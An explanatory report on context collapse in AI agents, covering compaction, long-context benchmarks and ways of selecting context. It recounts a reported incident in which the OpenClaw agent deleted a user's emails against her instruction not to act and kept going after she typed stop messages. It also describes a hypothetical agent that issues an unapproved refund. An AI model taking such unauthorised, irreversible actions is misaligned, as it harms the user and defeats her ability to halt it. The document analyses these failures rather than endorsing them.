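# Context collapse in AI agents: lost constraints, outdated documents and misapplied policies

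## What context collapse is and how an agent's context is put together

Context collapse refers to a group of failures in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the model works only from the text that the surrounding software supplies. That text may no longer include a rule the user gave an hour earlier, or the rule may be buried under thousands of lines of other material. The text may also contain an old document instead of the new one. The agent can then do something its user had ruled out, even though nobody attacked it or withdrew the rule.

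In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and handles email, calendars and similar chores. It had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she then gave it access to her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting anyway. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 what was going on, then typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes while the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

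Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reported that a speaker at Mobile World Congress the following week said it had deleted the entire inbox, but that looks like an exaggeration.

Yue said that the real inbox was too big and triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older conversation with a summary, and that the summary lost her instruction. This explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. She added that before the incident she had gone through the agent's configuration files to delete every instruction to "be proactive", and that she thought she might have missed one.

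The agent's explanation afterwards does little to show whether compaction had removed Yue's instruction. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", as quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*. Her question had just put the instruction back in the model's context, so the model could have produced this reply from the question alone, even if compaction had removed the original.

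A lost first instruction also doesn't explain why the stop messages did nothing. They were the newest text in the conversation, and OpenClaw summarizes older turns but keeps recent messages intact, according to its documentation page *Compaction*. The more likely cause is a separate piece of code that halts a run only when a whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and an exact match for "do not do that" as triggers, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). She had typed both phrases. The notes don't mention her, but her messages probably didn't match the earlier list and were treated as ordinary conversation.

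### From the full history to the decision state

An invented example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop, shows where a rule can go missing. At the start of the agent's session, a supervisor types, "No refund above 500 dollars without my approval." This is a standing constraint, a rule that stays in force until someone revokes it. Many cases later, a customer writes that an 800-dollar coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund.

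The software around the model, called the harness, puts the customer's message into a longer prompt before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt opens with general instructions and definitions of the available tools. It then includes a description of what the agent may do, the user's standing preferences, a note on the working environment, and the conversation so far. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight it should have. The software turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens in response.

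Those new tokens form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up this order". The model cannot look anything up itself, so the harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. In the refund case, the model might first request the order record and then a search of the shop's policy documents. The search is a form of retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents or notes and places the best matches in the context. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the model saves outside the prompt and reads back later, perhaps in another session.

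Every round makes the prompt longer. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request, while the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one model call, has to hold the output as well as the input. Sooner or later the harness must leave something out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, writes the whole step as

$$a_t = M(E(H_t))$$

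Here $H_t$ is the full history at step $t$, $E$ is the part of the harness that selects, cuts, summarizes and reorders that history, $M$ is the model, and $a_t$ is the resulting action. The output of $E$ is the decision state, the text the model receives just before it acts. The supervisor's rule may be in $H_t$, perhaps in a log on disk, but it can affect the 800-dollar refund only if it is also in $E(H_t)$.

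When the context window fills, engineers typically try compaction first, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The harness has a model summarize the conversation, then continues from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but leaves out redundant tool output. The agent continues with this summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance appears only later. For example, a summary could easily omit a limit on large refunds if every refund so far has been small, because the limit would seem irrelevant.

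Products differ in what they feed into the summary, which can affect whether rules survive. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, calls compaction "lossy by design" because it flattens the entire transcript, including user messages and earlier summaries. OpenClaw summarizes only the older turns, keeps the complete history on disk, and reminds the agent to save important notes to memory before it compacts. Early versions of Codex put a written summary into the conversation. Current versions insert an encrypted item instead, as Bolin explains, so a user cannot simply open it and check whether a rule survived.

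He also describes a gentler operation, tool-result clearing, which replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and leaves the user's messages alone, on the assumption that the agent can fetch a file or an email again if it needs to. Most of Yue's session was presumably email, so clearing might have freed enough space without removing her instruction. Storing the instruction in memory could also have protected it. After the incident, the agent wrote her approval rule into a memory file that survives compaction. Tom's Hardware observed that the rule had previously existed only in the chat.

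Some harnesses also leave stale text in the prompt on purpose. When a user changes Codex's approval settings halfway through a conversation, the harness appends a new permissions message instead of editing the old one, because keeping the beginning of the prompt unchanged lets the server reuse earlier computation. The prompt then contains two sets of permissions, and the model has to treat the later one as current.

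### Two uses of the term

Addy Osmani's *Context Collapse*, a short explanation for programmers who work with agents, defines the term broadly. The context window fills up, or the model's attention to early material weakens as the conversation grows, and the agent contradicts a decision made five minutes earlier or ignores a requirement given at the start of the task. The definition covers text that is still in the window as well as text that has dropped out of it.

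*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term much more narrowly, to mean a sudden shrinkage of the notes an agent has accumulated. Zhang and colleagues were studying systems that improve with practice by keeping notes on what works. In one such method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrites all the notes at each step. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications such as email and file storage. At step 60 the notes came to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent that the agent reached with no notes.

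The figures show that a model can destroy a useful context in a single rewrite, even with plenty of room left in the window. They come from one case study, so they do not measure how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to store the notes as separate entries that ordinary code adds and merges, so that no model ever rewrites the whole.

The rest of this report uses Osmani's broad sense of context collapse, because people who run agents meet the problem in more forms than shrinking notes. The definition has to be widened somewhat to include outdated documents, since an agent that relies on one may not have lost anything. As with Yue's inbox, though, the model acts on the text in its context, and that text is a poor guide to what is true or permitted now.

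### How much has to go

The advertised size of a context window overstates the room available for history. Santos-Grueiro's accounting starts from the window $W$ and subtracts two things:

$$B_{\text{usable}} = W - T_{\text{overhead}} - T_{\text{output}}$$

The fixed overhead consists of the system text, the tool definitions and the final request. The reserved output is space for the model's reply. Rules and data share the rest. Once the harness has set aside room for the rules in force, what remains is the data budget, and the pressure on it is

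$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{data}}}{B_{\text{data}}}$$

where $T_{\text{data}}$ counts all the material that could go in, such as messages, tool results and retrieved documents. While $\rho$ stays at or below 1, everything fits.

Suppose the refund agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, an overhead of 30,000 and 20,000 reserved for output. Its usable budget is 150,000 tokens. The shop keeps 5,000 of these for rules, which leaves 145,000 for data. By the time the customer with the coffee machine writes in, the session has accumulated 290,000 tokens of data:

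$$\rho = \frac{290{,}000}{200{,}000 - 30{,}000 - 20{,}000 - 5{,}000} = \frac{290{,}000}{145{,}000} = 2$$

At a pressure of $\rho = 2$, the harness has to delete half the data or condense it into a summary. In general, for $\rho$ above 1, the share that must go is $1 - 1/\rho$. If each refund case adds 2,900 tokens, the agent fills its data budget at the fiftieth case and reaches a pressure of 2 at the hundredth. With a million-token window and the same overheads, the pressure at the hundredth case would be about 0.31, and the data would not overflow the budget until roughly the 326th.

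Whoever built the harness chose to reserve 5,000 tokens for rules. The reserve lets the harness pin the rules, which means it keeps them word for word outside the summarized text and adds them back after each compaction. Without the reserve, the supervisor's sentence is part of the ordinary history, a dozen or so tokens among 290,000, and the summarizer may omit it. Yue's instruction also appears to have been part of the ordinary history.

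Agents in at least some published test runs stay far below a pressure of 2. Santos-Grueiro measured recorded runs of two agent frameworks, with 1,672 snapshots from customer-service tasks and 324 from software repair. The highest pressure was 0.044 in the customer-service runs and 0.113 in the repair runs, so these tasks ended long before anything had to be removed from the context. These results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that overflow is common. They are also a reason to be cautious about benchmarks, because an agent that does well on a short task has not yet had to work from a summary of a long one.

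### Five failures and three proposed remedies

Pressure accounts for only part of what can go wrong when the agent decides on the coffee machine. There are five distinct failures:

- The rule is present but the model does not follow it: the 500-dollar limit stands in the decision state, and the model issues the refund regardless.
- The rule disappears: compaction drops the limit, or softens it to something like "take care with large refunds", which no longer forbids anything.
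- The information is out of date: retrieval returns a superseded document, such as last year's refund terms, or the context still lists a parcel as missing after the warehouse has received it.
- The model applies the wrong policy: it takes a rule for business accounts and uses it on a private customer, an error known as misbinding when the rule itself is still visible.
- The agent ignores a permission: a search brings in another customer's file, and the reply discloses what is in it.

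Someone who sees only the finished refund often cannot tell these failures apart. An unapproved payment of 800 dollars could come from a disregarded rule, a missing rule, an old policy document or a misapplied exception, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others. For example, pinning the refund limit in the context does not help if the model reads it and pays out anyway.

Engineers and researchers disagree about the main remedy. Some favor larger windows and better-trained models, so that the harness can keep the detail and leave the model to pick out what matters. Zhang and colleagues lean this way, arguing that models work better from long, detailed contexts than from concise summaries. Anthropic's engineers treat attention as scarce at any window size and want the harness to select the smallest set of useful tokens for each step. A third view, represented by Santos-Grueiro's design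 guidance, is that software outside the prompt should hold the rules and the current state as structured records and run an action check, which is ordinary code that permits or blocks each tool call before it takes effect.

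## The case for larger windows and better-trained models

Anyone who shortens an agent's history has to guess what the agent will need later. A refund limit, for example, can seem irrelevant while every refund is small. Search software has a similar problem, because it ranks passages by their resemblance to the query, and the passage that settles a case may not resemble the query. People who favor larger windows want to avoid the guess by giving the model the whole record, so that it can look for the relevant parts when the question arrives.

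A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, gives the argument an exact form. Let $A$ be the correct action, $H$ the full history and $E(H)$ the text that the harness makes from it. Then

$$I(A; E(H)) \le I(A; H)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ tells about $X$. No summary or selection can hold more information about the right action than the full history does. But the theorem only bounds what an ideal reader could do. A real model may act better on a good extract than on the full record, because the record also contains a great deal of clutter. So the case for larger windows depends on how well actual models read long inputs.

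Supporters of larger windows and better-trained models have evidence that shortening context does damage. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues' case study, notes collapsed in a single rewrite. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI concedes that each compaction can drop details such as why an earlier fix failed. On retrieval, *LongR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason over long inputs, warns that "locally similar passages may omit supporting context needed to connect evidence".

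### From 32,000 tokens to a million and beyond

Context windows grew abruptly in February 2024, when Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of one million tokens, enough for more than 700,000 words. In marketing reprinted in *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026), Google compared this with 32,000 tokens for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Google also said it had reached 10 million tokens in research.

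Breunig recalls that by the end of that year people were saying "RAG is dead". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having the model answer from retrieved passages. The rival plan was to "just put everything in the context and let the model sort it out". Breunig criticizes that plan and is editing a handbook on selecting context, so his summary may be a little unfair.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout then arrived with a 10-million-token window but disappointed people. In April 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* described Llama 4's long window as barely useful beyond simple word searches. OpenAI's o3 did far better with a window of only 200,000 tokens, a fiftieth of Scout's. It scored 100 per cent at 128,000 tokens on Fiction.LiveBench, which tests whether a model can follow a complicated story. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next with 90.6 per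 cent.

In the spring of 2026, AI Central's *The million token models* listed five models with million-token windows and argued that window size no longer set them apart. The large laboratories have mostly kept their models' windows at that size. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still has a one-million-token window, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

One reason is the cost of attention, the operation in which a model compares tokens with one another. Doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. Going from 128,000 tokens to a million, which is not quite eight times as much text, therefore takes about 61 times as many:

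$$\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{128{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 61$$

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, claims to have avoided this quadratic growth in cost. For each query, its model picks the positions that matter and computes attention over those alone. DeepSeek had already shipped a similar model, but that model's selection step still scores every pair of tokens. Subquadratic says its own does not. In May 2026 SoylentNews relayed the company's figures, which include a 12-million-token window and speedups over ordinary attention of 7.2 times at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times at a million. The two speedups are roughly consistent with each other, since a model whose cost grew linearly with length would go from 7.2 times faster to about 56 times faster over that range, but the company was measuring its own product. In December, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context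 reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026) reported on Savant, a newer model the company has aimed at agents.

### How well models read a full window

The oldest and easiest of these tests is needle search, in which testers hide one sentence in a mass of irrelevant text and ask the model for it. Subquadratic reports 92.1 per cent accuracy at 12 million tokens, which is impressive for the length. At that rate, though, the model would miss a refund limit hidden in the text about one time in thirteen.

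Multi-item recall is harder. In MRCR, a benchmark from OpenAI, a long artificial conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal. The model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the sixth, so it must tell similar requests apart as well as find the topic. An agent that has handled a hundred similar refund cases has much the same problem. In December 2025 OpenAI claimed a score of nearly 100 per cent on the version with four such requests at up to 256,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Developers now mostly report results on the version with eight.

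GraphWalks tests multi-step reasoning. It fills the context window with a list of links between nodes in a network. In the "parents" task, the model names every node that links directly to a given node. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it follows links outward from a starting node and names the nodes it reaches at a set distance. The F1 score penalizes both missed and wrong nodes.

The table gives 2026 results at two lengths. OpenAI published its own results, while All Things How and Agentpedia report figures from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models.

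| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 8 items | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256K | 78.3% at 1M | All Things How |
| MRCR v2, 8 items | Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256K | 32.2% at 1M | All Things How |
| MRCR v2, 8 items | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256K–512K | 73.8% at 512K–1M | OpenAI |
| MRCR v2, 8 items | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% at 256K–512K | 96.3% at 512K–1M | OpenAI |
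| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 F1 at 256K | 68.1 F1 at 1M | Agentpedia |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 F1 at 256K | 79.4 F1 at 1M | Agentpedia |

Every model in the table loses accuracy as the input grows, but some lose far more than others. Astra drops less than four points. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems of long context. That seems fair for recall, though OpenAI ran the test itself and reports each model's best result at any effort setting. A year earlier, in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 26.3 per cent at a million tokens, according to Google's own figures, reported by R&D World, although on shorter inputs it had roughly matched Opus 4.6's later score at full length.

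Long-context performance has also fallen from one version to the next at least once. Opus 4.7 scored 46 points lower than Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, even though it scored higher on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with 87.6 per cent against 80.8. A company that upgraded its agent for the coding gains would also have got a model that was much worse at handling long histories, and it could not have known this from the advertised window size, which stayed the same.

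Length matters less for some tasks than for others. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task and 79.4 on breadth-first search, both at a million tokens. Because the window was the same size, the 18-point gap must come mostly from having to chain one finding to the next in breadth-first search. Agents often have to do the same, for example when a refund rule refers to a list of exempt products and the list refers to a supplier's warranty.

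### Models that manage their own context

A job that lasts for days exceeds even a million-token window, so the agent needs a way to carry information from one window to the next. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks", partly by using its own notes. Developers can train a model to carry information over well instead of relying on a fixed instruction such as "summarize the conversation".

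Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, can be applied to compaction. The model works on a task until its window fills, writes a summary, and continues from the summary alone. A grader scores the finished task, and training makes the choices in successful runs more likely, including the wording of the summary. A run tends to fail if the summary omits a fact the model needs later, so over many runs the model learns to keep such facts.

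The weak point of trained compaction is the grader, because training protects a rule only if breaking it lowers the model's reward. If the grader checks only whether an inbox ends up tidy, a summary that has lost "ask before deleting" will score as well as one that kept it, and perhaps better, since asking takes time.

Recursive reading lets a model work with a long text without summarizing it. The harness stores the text in a file or a program variable and gives the model only the question and a way to run code. The model searches the text or splits it up, sends pieces to new calls to itself, and combines the answers. A refund agent could search its complete log for the word "approval", pass the surrounding messages to a second call, and ask whether any limit covers the coffee machine. The log stays intact, but the model can apply the limit only if it runs that search.

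Codex now works partly along these lines. Astra keeps notes as it works, and when the window fills, the notes carry over into a new one, so Codex doesn't have to repeatedly compress the whole conversation into one summary. Astra can still search the earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes. OpenAI launched this as an experimental option and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. The announcement includes no scores comparing this method with ordinary compaction.

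A result on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, suggests how much such arrangements matter. The benchmark consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Willison notes that the better run also cost less, at about 19,000 dollars against 26,000. The model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference depended on what the harness carried forward. This weakens the case for relying on the model to make the harness unimportant, although it's unclear how much each feature contributed because the two were tested together.

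Anthropic's main long-context test, ProgramBench, has a similar mixture. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to rebuild the source code without internet access or decompilation tools. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran 166 of the 200 tasks in five episodes each. Every episode began with an empty window of up to a million tokens and the code left by the previous episode. Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of the hidden tests after one episode and 93 per cent after five, while Opus 4.8 rose from 80 to 90 per cent.

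Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding, and ProgramBench is the only entry under that heading in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 as well. It is certainly closer to paid work than finding the sixth poem. But the code on disk preserved progress between episodes, so the ten-point gain reflects an agent's ability to resume from a written record at least as much as its ability to read a full window. The scores also aren't broken down by input length, so they can't be plotted as a curve like MRCR's.

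Anthropic itself doesn't always let the context window fill. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it gave Opus 5 budgets of up to 10 million tokens and triggered compaction at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the available window.

### Reading everything against retrieval

Long context is clearly more accurate than simple retrieval. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared the two on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, and on Infinity-Bench, whose inputs typically exceed 100,000 tokens. A model that read the full text scored 58.4 per cent on LongBench v2 and 52.1 per cent on Infinity-Bench, compared with 41.2 and 36.8 per cent with basic retrieval. Gaps of 15 to 17 points are unlikely to be due to chance, and they support the claim that retrieval often leaves out something the model needed.

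*LongR* also supports this case. It trains a model to consult evidence in the supplied text while it reasons, and the trained model beat both basic retrieval and an agent that could search repeatedly. Adding basic retrieval to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raised its LongBench v2 score only from 32.99 to 34.59. Repeated searching still depends on good queries, and an early miss can cause errors in every later step.

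Full reading costs more, though, and most questions don't seem to need it. *Beyond the Context Window* also tested a router that tries retrieval first and sends a question to the long-context model only when retrieval looks inadequate, which happened for 18.2 per cent of questions. The router scored 56.9 per cent on LongBench v2, within the margin of error for full reading (56.0 to 60.7), and cut the average cost of a question from 8.2 cents to 2.4. *RAGSmith* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier comparisons that full reading can be more accurate, but that retrieval with occasional full reading comes close for far less money.

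An agent pays this cost at every step, because each model call rereads the prompt. Take the refund agent at its hundredth case, with 290,000 tokens of data and 35,000 of overhead and rules, now running in a million-token window. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input at 8 dollars per million tokens, and at 40 cents when the server can reuse earlier computation:

$$325{,}000 \times \frac{\$8}{10^6} = \$2.60 \qquad\qquad 325{,}000 \times \frac{\$0.40}{10^6} = \$0.13$$

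At full price, the input for a hundred further calls costs 260 dollars, which is far too much for a shop that sells coffee machines. It costs about 13 dollars when nearly all of it is reused. Reuse requires the beginning of the context to stay unchanged, so the cheaper way to run a long context also leaves old text in place. Some providers have also charged extra for long inputs. OpenAI doubled GPT-5.4's input price beyond 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic dropped its surcharge in March 2026, according to AI Central.

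Sources disagree on how much delay full reading adds. It took 48.5 seconds in *Beyond the Context Window*, and AI Central puts the wait before the first word at more than two minutes for a full window. Yet *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) found full reading slightly faster on average across 324 paired observations, at 4.69 seconds against 5.09 for keyword retrieval and 5.40 for retrieval by meaning. Neither difference was statistically significant. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that searching itself takes time, and that caching, network conditions and answer length all affect the total. Input length probably explains much of the disagreement. Full reading may add no delay worth avoiding for a modest set of documents, but a customer waiting on a live chat would notice 48 seconds.

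Accuracy can also depend on where information sits in the window. *Beyond the Context Window* reports that the full-reading model's accuracy fell by 14 points when the relevant item was in the middle of a 500,000-token input. If a supervisor changes the refund limit halfway through a long session, the new limit is also in the middle. Astra's recall scores suggest that newer models may have largely fixed this problem, but an operator would have to check the model it runs.

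### What a recall score leaves open

MRCR gives a model full marks for reproducing the right poem, and doesn't test whether the model will refrain from an action because of something it read. An agent could recite the supervisor's 500-dollar limit and still pay out 800 dollars without lowering its recall score. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at keeping to earlier constraints when the user changes direction. That ability is closer to what the shop needs, but it is different from the recall measured by the 96.3 per cent score.

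Being able to recall a source also doesn't show whether it is valid. MRCR defines the right answer by its position in the conversation, but a window that holds both last year's refund terms and this year's contains two answers that the model can quote equally well. Larger windows make this more common because nobody has to remove the old terms to make room. Better reading can also make permission problems worse. For a model to read everything, the harness must load everything, including other customers' files, and a model with excellent recall can repeat those files more accurately.

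To show that larger windows prevent these failures, supporters would need to fill several hundred thousand tokens with a mix of current rules, withdrawn documents and private files, give the agent real tools, and count how often it does something it shouldn't. More MRCR results at greater lengths won't settle the question.

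## The case for selecting what the model sees

People who favor selection think that a model gets worse at using relevant text when irrelevant text surrounds it. They call choosing the smallest sufficient context at each step "context engineering." On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Breunig explained why the job needed a new name. "Prompt engineering" described it well enough for chatbots, where the user writes the prompt, but in an agent the user, the harness and the model all add to the context and change it as the work goes on.

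Even the smallest sufficient context can be long. Anthropic warns developers that an agent needs enough information at the start to behave as intended. The refund agent probably doesn't need yesterday's parcel-tracking results, but it does need the 500-dollar limit.

### Why extra text might do harm

Anthropic compares attention to a budget that every additional token draws on. It argues that a model's ability to relate tokens gets "stretched thin" because the number of token pairs grows much faster than the input. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models are trained less on connecting distant passages. Anthropic expects precision to decline gradually with length. These mechanisms are plausible, but Anthropic doesn't measure them, and more training on long texts should weaken the effect. The argument is therefore not enough to predict how much precision a particular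 model loses at a particular length.

Breunig (2025), in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, sorts the damage into four types:

- Context poisoning: an error enters the context and the model keeps referring to it.
- Context distraction: the context grows so long that the model leans on it and neglects what it learned in training.
- Context confusion: superfluous material leads to a worse response.
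- Context clash: parts of the context contradict each other.

Breunig's examples of poisoning and distraction come from Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. In the 2004 remake, the player has to give a thirsty guard some tea. Breunig recounted in an October 2026 talk that Gemini spent many hours looking for tea in the 1996 original, which doesn't require it. Presumably the model had learned about the tea from text on the remake. A shorter context wouldn't have prevented that mistake, but deleting the false goal from the agent's notes might have ended it. Google also noticed that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, but called this anecdotal.

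The evidence for confusion and clash comes from more controlled tests. A compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B failed a query when its prompt described 46 tools, all of which fitted in the window, but succeeded when the prompt described 19. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce split complete benchmark prompts across several messages, keeping the information the same. Scores fell by 39 per cent on average, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models guessed at an answer before they had all the facts, then relied on the wrong guess. Breunig lists this result under clash but explains it as confusion, so his types overlap. The models had received all the information they needed, and a larger window would not have prevented the wrong guesses.

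### Chroma's experiments

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which did much to popularize the phrase "context rot", tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval technology, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but it published its code. Its experiments keep the task fixed and vary only the amount of text. Chroma points out that GraphWalks doesn't do this, because a longer input there also means a larger network to search. The drop in 2026 models' GraphWalks scores on longer inputs therefore can't be attributed to length alone.

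Chroma changed needle search so that it depended less on matching words. It wrote eight needles that resembled the question to different degrees and tested them at eight input lengths and eleven positions. Models handled even the least similar needles well in short inputs. As Chroma added irrelevant text, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for needles that resembled the question less. This matters for the refund agent because a customer who writes "my machine arrived smashed" uses none of the words in a rule about approvals.

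An item's position in the input made no notable difference in this test. However, *Beyond the Context Window* reported a 14-point loss for items in the middle of a very long input, so the effect of position probably depends on the task and the model.

Chroma then added distractors, sentences on the right topic that give the wrong answer. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave advice from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. An agent's history contains many such distractors, such as the refund terms for a different product.

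In the comparison closest to an agent's situation, Chroma used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Each of 306 questions came with either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and letting models reason before answering narrowed the gap but did not close it. Chroma built the short versions from labels that marked where the answer was, with some corrections by hand, so the gap shows what perfect selection would gain. A harness has to select the relevant text without such labels, and often without the question.

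Clutter alone doesn't explain all of Chroma's results. All 18 models found the needle more easily when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order than when the text made sense. When asked to copy a run of one repeated word, models made more mistakes as the run grew, and the small model Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and wrote about going to the beach. Chroma doesn't claim to know why performance declines. Its evidence therefore supports the advice to leave out irrelevant text, but not the advice to keep a context tidy.

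### What has changed with newer models

The models Chroma tested are now well over a year old. In the MRCR recall tests, the decline that Chroma found in every model in 2025 is still severe in Claude Opus 4.7 but has nearly gone in GPT-6 Astra. Unlike Chroma's tests, these don't compare full and focused inputs, so they don't measure how much selection would still help Astra.

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) comes closer with an agent built on GPT-5.4. Semenov and Dorofeev varied how many tokens of history the agent could keep while it worked on coding and terminal tasks. Raising the limit above 120,000 tokens brought no gain in accuracy, and lowering it to about 50,000 brought no measurable loss. These results count against the idea that a longer history improves such work. They also fit poorly with the theory of scarce attention, which predicts that the smaller context should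 do better. Semenov and Dorofeev claim that a tighter limit improves quality, but the benefit they measured was lower cost.

In his October 2026 talk, Breunig argued that model makers inadvertently create new challenges when they pursue new capabilities. For example, million-token context windows made it much easier to fit material in, but also created more opportunities for all four of his failure types. He also gave an everyday example, saying he switches off the memory feature in ChatGPT and Claude because the model takes notes on both his work and a project with his son, then mixes them up.

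When O'Reilly asked him in 2025 whether a handbook on the subject would soon be obsolete, he replied that people struggle to give each other clear instructions too, however intelligent they are. That is a good reason to think somebody will always have to resolve contradictions in a context, but it doesn't show that a context's length will itself keep causing harm.

### Ways to keep the context small

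Developers combine several techniques, which differ in what they take in and what they leave for the model to read.

| Technique | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing tool results | A conversation full of old results | Code replaces old results with placeholders | The same conversation without the bulk |
| Notes in files | Findings and decisions so far | The agent saves them and rereads them later | A short record that outlasts the window |
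| Fetching on demand | File paths, saved queries or links | The agent opens the part it needs | One passage from a large collection |
| Sub-agents | A single well-defined question | Another agent investigates in its own window | A summary, often of 1,000–2,000 tokens |
| Restarting | Requirements scattered over a session | Someone writes them up and opens a new session | One complete brief without failed attempts |

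Anthropic considers clearing old raw results one of the safest methods, since an agent rarely needs to see them again. Much of what they contain was never useful. Thoughtworks' *Context rot in AI agents* gives the example of a test run that prints hundreds of lines when the agent needs only the failed check and a few lines around it.

Notes let an agent keep exact state over a very long job. A Claude agent that played Pokémon recorded how many steps it had spent training on a route and how many levels its Pokémon had gained, and it used those notes to continue after each context reset. But an agent relies on its own notes, so a false entry can cause errors in every later context window.

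Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions into the context at the start, then uses search commands to find files and can read just the first or last lines of a large one. File names, folders and dates help it guess which files are worth opening. Anthropic acknowledges that searching during a task is slower than using material prepared in advance, and that an agent without good guidance can waste its context on fruitless searches.

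A sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens that the main agent never sees. This keeps the main agent's context uncluttered, but the main agent misses any warning that the sub-agent leaves out of its summary. Context-Folding, a related method that Semenov and Dorofeev describe, trains a single model to branch into a side task and return with a short message. The method kept the main thread near 8,000 tokens while the model processed more than 100,000.

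The experiment with split prompts gives a direct reason to restart. If a model's early wrong answers make its later ones worse, a new session with the full specification removes those early answers from the context. Whoever writes the specification still has to remember every requirement, including those the user mentioned in passing.

### Context Window Lifecycle

In Semenov and Dorofeev's own design, Context Window Lifecycle, the agent labels its work so that ordinary code can later remove whole units of it, called episodes. The agent marks the beginning and end of each episode with a special tool. Exploratory episodes gather information, and action episodes change something. When the agent opens an action episode, it names the exploratory episodes that the action depends on.

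The refund agent might open an exploratory episode to read the coffee machine's order record and the refund terms, and close it with a short description of what it learned. It would then open an action episode, name the earlier one as a dependency, and send the refund request. When the context exceeds its limit, the software goes through these steps:

1. It protects the user's messages, everything before the first marker and any unfinished episode.
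2. It picks the oldest finished action episode, because the results of that action already exist outside the context. If there is none, it picks the oldest exploratory episode that no remaining action depends on.
3. It strips that episode in stages. Reasoning goes first if the episode is exploratory, then bulky output such as search results, then smaller items such as file contents.
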